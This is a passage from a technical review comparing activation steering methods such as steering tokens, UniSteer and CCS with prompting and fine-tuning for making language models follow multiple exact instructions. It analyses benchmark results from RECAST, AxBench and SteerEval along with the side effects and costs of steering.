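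| Method | Two familiar rules | Two, new | Three familiar rules | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA weights | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written rules | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens and written rules | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Steering tokens work about as well as written rules on familiar combinations, as expected, since they were trained to imitate written rules. Failures on these combinations are also close to independent. When familiar rules were written out, Qwen3 8B followed a single rule 94.8% of the time. If failures were independent, it would follow three at once 85% of the time, and the observed rate was 83.7%. New combinations are harder for every method, including written rules, which involve no extra training.

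The summed vectors did badly partly because the researchers added them all at layer 10 with the same strength and left the rules out of the prompt. The answers were mostly broken text. But better settings might not have helped much. Without written instructions, Stolfo and colleagues reached only about 30% compliance with single format rules, and at that rate two independent rules would both be met about 9% of the time.

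On new combinations of three rules, steering tokens alone did better than written rules in four of the seven models and worse in the other three. Using both did better than written rules alone in all seven, with the largest gain in Llama 3 8B, from 40.2% to 52.9%.

Radevski and colleagues also tested Qwen3 14B with four rules by adding a JSON format requirement. The joint rate was 64.4% with written rules, 53.5% with tokens and 67.5% with both. With tokens alone, the rate varied by an average of 60 points depending on their order. The "and" token therefore works beyond the pairs it was trained on, but with four rules it is no longer a good substitute for writing the rules down.

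## Activation steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the steering methods described so far need a separate vector, gate or token for each rule, and a way to combine them. Shi and colleagues developed UniSteer, which takes the whole list of rules as one piece of text. They scored it and four other steering methods on RECAST-5 and RECAST-10. One of their three models was Qwen2.5 7B, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family and size, so the two sets of scores allow a rough comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning.

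### How UniSteer edits an activation

UniSteer uses flow matching, a technique borrowed from image generation. A second network learns to turn random noise into activations that fit a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless". Its training repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads an example answer, and the software records the activation a at one layer and token.
2. A text encoder turns the description of that answer, such as its list of constraints, into numbers.
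3. The software draws a random vector a<sub>0</sub> and mixes it with the activation. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the activation:

$$a_t=(1-t)\,a_0+t\,a$$

4. The network receives the mixture, t, the description, the layer and the token's position. It learns to predict the velocity a − a<sub>0</sub>, which points from the noise to the activation.

Suppose the activation is (4, 2), the noise is (0, 1) and t is 0.75. The mixture is then (3, 1.75) and the correct velocity is (4, 1). Many other pairs of noise and activation could have produced the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all possible pairs. That average depends on the description, which makes steering possible.

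UniSteer steers an answer by moving the current activation h part of the way back towards noise under a source description, then forward again under a target description. Generating a new activation from pure noise would erase the information h carries about the text so far. On RECAST, the full path has ten steps, and UniSteer takes one step back and one forward. The target description contains all the constraints at once.

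A setting called the guidance scale, w, exaggerates the effect of the description. The network predicts one velocity v with the description c and another with an empty one, and the software multiplies the difference by w. If the source description is empty and guidance applies only on the way forward, the whole edit is approximately

$$h'\approx h+0.1\,w\,\bigl(v(h,c)-v(h,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

With these settings, UniSteer is close to an ordinary steering vector with strength 0.1w, except that its direction depends on the current activation, the token's position and the full text of the description.

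### Ten exact rules in one description

The text encoder is a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Such models are usually trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A vector of about a thousand numbers is more than large enough to encode ten rules. Specifying one rule by its type (one of nine), a number up to 500 and a word from a list of 50,000 takes fewer than 30 bits, so ten rules need at most 300 bits.

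Precision is a more likely obstacle than space. "At most 180 words" and "at most 190 words" mean nearly the same thing, so an embedding model probably gives them similar embeddings, yet a 185-word answer satisfies only the second. UniSteer's training leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can't make the encoder preserve such details. The flow network also has to turn each required phrase into a change at one middle layer, including phrases absent from its training data.

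The steering signal may not need to contain the exact values, because they are still in the prompt. UniSteer might convey only that the answer has a required phrase and a length limit, strengthening the model's attention to those kinds of rules. The vectors for exact sentence counts that Stolfo and colleagues used alongside written rules may work similarly. One could test this by giving UniSteer a description with the right types of rules but the wrong words and numbers. If the gain remained, the exact values would have come from the prompt.

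Shi and colleagues built a CAA vector for opening-word rules and measured how closely UniSteer's edits matched its direction at each token. The match was clearly better at the start of the answer than in the middle or at the end, so UniSteer doesn't edit every token the same way.

Openings are the easiest case, though, because they always come first and the network has information about each token's position. The position of a closing phrase depends on the length of the answer. The CAA vector also averages over many different openings, so an edit that matches it well may not contain the particular word requested.

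### What steering added on RECAST

The RECAST tests kept the original prompt and all its constraints during steering, so the unsteered scores below measure prompting alone and the steered scores measure prompting plus steering.

RepE steers along the main direction of variation among activation differences. LoReFT learns from example answers how to edit a small part of the activation. ODESteer moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction each time. Shi and colleagues fitted CAA and these three comparison methods to types of constraint, such as closing words, so only UniSteer's steering signal included the exact wording of each constraint. The table gives RSR in percent for RECAST-5 and RECAST-10.

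| Model and test | Unsteered | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, RECAST-5 | 12.85 | 13.65 | 14.46 | 12.65 | 9.61 | 14.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RECAST-10 | 5.62 | 5.82 | 5.82 | 5.22 | 3.61 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, RECAST-5 | 11.04 | 11.24 | 12.85 | 10.44 | 13.66 | 12.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, RECAST-10 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 4.82 | 4.81 | 5.04 | 6.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RECAST-5 | 21.49 | 20.68 | 21.29 | 20.06 | 15.06 | 21.49 |
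| Qwen2.5 7B, RECAST-10 | 10.44 | 10.04 | 11.45 | 8.84 | 9.04 | 13.05 |

UniSteer has the highest RECAST-10 score for every model. It improves on the unsteered model in five of the six rows and ties with it in the other.

These gains are small in absolute terms. The percentages fit a test of about 498 requests, so on RECAST-5 UniSteer produced 9, 9 and 0 more successful answers than the unsteered models. On RECAST-10 it produced 6, 8 and 13 more. The largest gain, from 10.44% to 13.05%, has a standard error of

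$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1044\times 0.8956+0.1305\times 0.8695}{498}}\approx 2.0\text{ points}$$

if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. The gain of 2.6 points is then about 1.3 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce.

Both sets of answers respond to the same requests, so a paired test would be more sensitive. If steering fixed b answers and broke c, the gain in standard errors is

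$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The same net gain of 13 answers would be 2.0 standard errors if 28 were fixed and 15 broken, but 1.5 if 45 were fixed and 32 broken. Shi and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

ODESteer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's RECAST-5 score from 21.49% to 15.06%, a drop of 32 answers. This is the only change from an unsteered score that exceeds two standard errors by the unpaired measure. LoReFT scored slightly below the unsteered model in all six rows.

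### Tuning, answer length and overlap

The way Shi and colleagues chose UniSteer's settings may have inflated its gain. For the three methods in the table other than UniSteer and CAA, they say they chose settings on a validation split separate from the test. For UniSteer, they say only that they searched guidance scales from 5 to 30 in steps of 5, separately for each model and test. Their analysis of this search compares scores on the tests themselves, RECAST-5 and RECAST-10.

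If the reported score is the best of six test scores, some of the gain is luck. A single score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of six independent scores would on average be 1.7 points above the true rate. Scores on the same requests tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be a substantial part of the 2.6-point gain.

The best scale also varied without a clear pattern. For Llama, it was larger with five constraints than with ten, while for Qwen2.5 1.5B it was slightly larger with ten. But UniSteer improved Qwen2.5 7B's RECAST-10 score at several scales, so that result doesn't depend on one particular scale.

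No steering scale consistently helped Qwen2.5 7B on RECAST-5. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing disturbs a model that already follows the constraints. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the unsteered model's success rate of only 21.49%, although requests with no program-checked rule may account for some of the failures.

Answers could be at most 512 tokens long, or roughly 380 English words, so a longer answer would lose its ending, including any required closing words. If steering made answers shorter, it could raise RSR just because fewer would be cut off. The pass rates for closing words and the number of cut-off answers would show whether this happened.

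Like the models fine-tuned on RECAST-30K, UniSteer may have been trained on the test requests. Its roughly 270,000 training examples include what Shi and colleagues call the training part of RECAST-5 and RECAST-10. If that means the versions of RECAST-30K with at most five or ten constraints, the training data may include the test tasks and sample answers.

The other steering methods used the same data and mostly gained little, so overlap alone doesn't guarantee a gain. But a single vector can't memorize thousands of requests, whereas UniSteer's network might retain much of the data after ten passes through it.

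### Prompted, steered and fine-tuned models side by side

Qwen2.5 7B is the only model size that appears in both sets of RECAST results. Its fine-tuned versions start from the base model, while the steered version starts from the Instruct model.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Source | RECAST-5 | RECAST-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Shi and colleagues | 21.49 | 10.44 |
| Instruct with UniSteer | Shi and colleagues | 21.49 | 13.05 |
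| Instruct | Guo and colleagues | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Instruct with DVR's checking and revision | Guo and colleagues | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Base, SFT on the original Tülu data | Guo and colleagues | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| Base, SFT on RECAST-30K | Guo and colleagues | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| Base, SFT on RECAST-30K, then RLVC | Guo and colleagues | 22.5 | 19.0 |

With five constraints, neither steering nor fine-tuning clearly improves on the ordinary Instruct model. With ten constraints, RLVC scores highest, 6.5 points above the Instruct model in the same study. UniSteer's gain is 2.6 points.

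RLVC's gain is also 13 answers, but out of about 200, so it is about 1.8 times its standard error. The difference between the two gains is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.2, so these scores suggest but don't establish that fine-tuning helps more.

The comparison is also loose because the two gains have different kinds of baseline. RLVC's gain is the difference between the Instruct model, which had the developer's instruction tuning, and the RLVC model, which had RECAST training instead. UniSteer's gain is the difference between the same model with and without steering. RLVC's gain over the base model fine-tuned on the original Tülu data is 1.5 points with five constraints and 6 with ten.

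The two groups also used different numbers of requests and may have allowed different answer lengths. RLVC's training allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, twice UniSteer's test limit. The two groups' scores for the plain Instruct model are almost identical on RECAST-5 but differ by 2.1 points on RECAST-10, nearly as much as UniSteer's whole gain. Chance could explain that difference, and so could the shorter limit if requests with more constraints need longer answers.

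A better experiment would test every version on the same held-out requests with the same limit. It would also steer the RLVC model, since steering and fine-tuning might fix different failures.

### One property at a time

UniSteer's effects were much larger when the prompt didn't mention the desired property. Shi and colleagues steered models towards evil, hallucination or sycophancy, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average score for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 5 to 82 with UniSteer and to 81 with plain CAA. These traits are much broader than exact rules, and the test didn't include a prompt that asks for them.

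Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made that comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. A good answer had to work the concept into a response to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

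$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

An answer with two 2s and a 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. A method therefore can't do well by mentioning the bridge in every sentence and ignoring the question. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For each steering vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

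| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, with a learned edit | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| SFT | all weights | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one learned direction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | activations, along an average difference as in CAA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
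| SAE | activations, along a direction found without labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from the larger model, since LoReFT did equally well in the 2B model. A more capable model can make better use of a written request, so the results for small models probably understate what prompting can do today.

Steering's rank depends partly on how it is defined. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning because it learns from example answers. But LoReFT doesn't change the model's weights. It changes activations as the model writes, which makes it activation steering in the usual sense. If LoReFT counts as steering, a steering method came second, ahead of full fine-tuning (SFT), although SFT covered only 20 of the concepts.

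LoReFT did well on AxBench but slightly lowered every score on RECAST. In AxBench, steering has to supply a concept missing from the prompt, while in RECAST it has to help a model follow exact rules that are already in the prompt.

### From a general aim to an exact token

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which tests how steering changes as the target becomes more exact. It covers language features, personality and sentiment, each at three levels. In one example, the first level is to make the text more redundant, the second is to do so by restating each point immediately, and the third is to use the string "(i.e.,". The third level closely resembles a keyword rule, though GPT-4.1 mini rather than a program scored the outputs.

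The table averages SteerEval's results over the three domains and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Each score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, on a scale from 0 to 4. RePS learns a steering vector from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
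| Prompting | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompting with three pairs of examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering does about as well as a prompt without examples for general aims. But when the model must produce an exact string, DiffMean's score falls almost to the unsteered level and RePS loses more than half of its score, while prompting does as well as before. Xu and colleagues also found that increasing the steering strength often failed to produce the string even after it had damaged the rest of the answer.

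DiffMean probably fails because it averages over the whole answer. SteerEval's matching and non-matching answers share most of their wording, and if only two tokens in a hundred differ, much of the difference is lost in the average. RePS avoids this by training the vector to make the right answers more likely. But it still adds the same vector at every token, even though the string belongs in only one or two places.

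SteerEval tests one target at a time, so it doesn't measure how well steering handles several constraints at once. Its results suggest that steering for RECAST-style rules is difficult even before vectors are combined, since simple vectors already work poorly for a single exact string.

### Side effects of stronger steering

A steering method can raise the score for its target by damaging the rest of the model's behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods for this problem on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 15 measures cover mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness, bias and refusals, among others, and include IFEval, which tests whether a steered model still follows the rules in its prompt.

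These results for Gemma 2 2B show the trade-off on three of the measures, each scored from 0 to 2. A-PSR uses learned directions in every layer and adjusts their strength at each token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
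| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR and LoReFT express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but their answers follow the instruction less closely. Fine-tuning also follows the instruction less closely than prompting. DiffMean is worse than prompting on all three measures.

Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, scaled so that each counts equally. In both models, any steering method with a stronger effect on the target than prompting also had larger side effects on average. This result depends on the equal weighting, and a user who mainly wants a strong effect might accept the larger side effects.

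The loss of relevance is a serious drawback when a model must follow several rules, because a vector that helps with one rule might make the model worse at the task or at the other rules. RSR would reflect broken rules but not an off-topic answer, so evaluations of steering methods should also include the model-based scores. Shi and colleagues report only RSR for RECAST.

Steering was also less reliable when the prompts changed language. Most methods were trained on English examples and then tested on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined score, while A-PSR kept 92% and DiffMean kept 46%. The target usually still appeared, but the answers became less relevant or less fluent.

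### Where steering beats prompting

Steering does better on some broad properties. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes CCS, which removes unrelated features from a steering vector. If most examples of a friendly tone are about cooking, a vector computed as the plain difference between average activations will push the model towards cooking as well as friendliness. CCS compares the target with several other concepts and keeps only the directions in which activations vary more for the target than for the others.

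In one test, about 90% of a concept's examples came from one group of topics. The score of CCS fell by 12%, while the score of an otherwise similar vector without CCS's filtering fell by 46%.

The main results for Gemma 2 9B show how much the outcome depends on the property. The first three rows use a 0–100 scale, and AxBench uses a 0–2 scale.

| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | CAA | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
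| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| AxBench concepts | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

CCS beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, although its lead on personality in Qwen3 8B was small (86.3 to 85.8). Prompting scored higher on AxBench, where the answer has to mention a specific subject.

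The prompts in this comparison were short instructions such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses," while the strength and other settings of CCS were tuned separately for each concept. A carefully written prompt might close some of the gap, especially on truthfulness, where prompting did worse than giving no instruction.

Steering may also hold up better than prompting in long conversations, depending on the method. Xenos and colleagues followed five AxBench concepts through 20 turns with Qwen3 8B and counted the replies that both expressed the concept and read fluently. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the steering method CCS and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. With CAA, another steering method, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself.

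Exact rules may behave differently, since the models in *ComplexIF* showed no such fading over their shorter conversations.

### Cost, control and access

A simple steering vector takes only a small set of examples to build, adds very little computation per token and takes up no room in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that DiffMean kept a relatively large part of its modest effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more data.

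UniSteer takes more computation than steering with a fixed vector. Each language model needs its own flow network, which Shi and colleagues trained on two GPUs. On RECAST, the network also has to run at least twice for every token the model generates. But a user can change the rules by changing the description, without building new vectors.

Fine-tuning requires extra computation during training, but none when the model answers a request. Guo and colleagues used eight GPUs for each stage. RLVC took 200 steps, with 512 requests per step and 16 answers per request, so about 1.6 million answers had to be generated and checked.

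Developers can switch steering off for some answers, which is an advantage over full fine-tuning but not over prompting. The main advantage over prompting is that steering has an adjustable strength. A developer can raise or lower a number to get slightly shorter or much shorter answers, whereas rewording "be brief" has less predictable effects. Adjustable strength helps little with a rule such as "exactly three bullet points", which an answer either follows or doesn't.

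Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Developers who can only send text to a model and receive text back can't add a steering vector unless the provider supports it, but they can still write the rules in the prompt and check the answer with a program.
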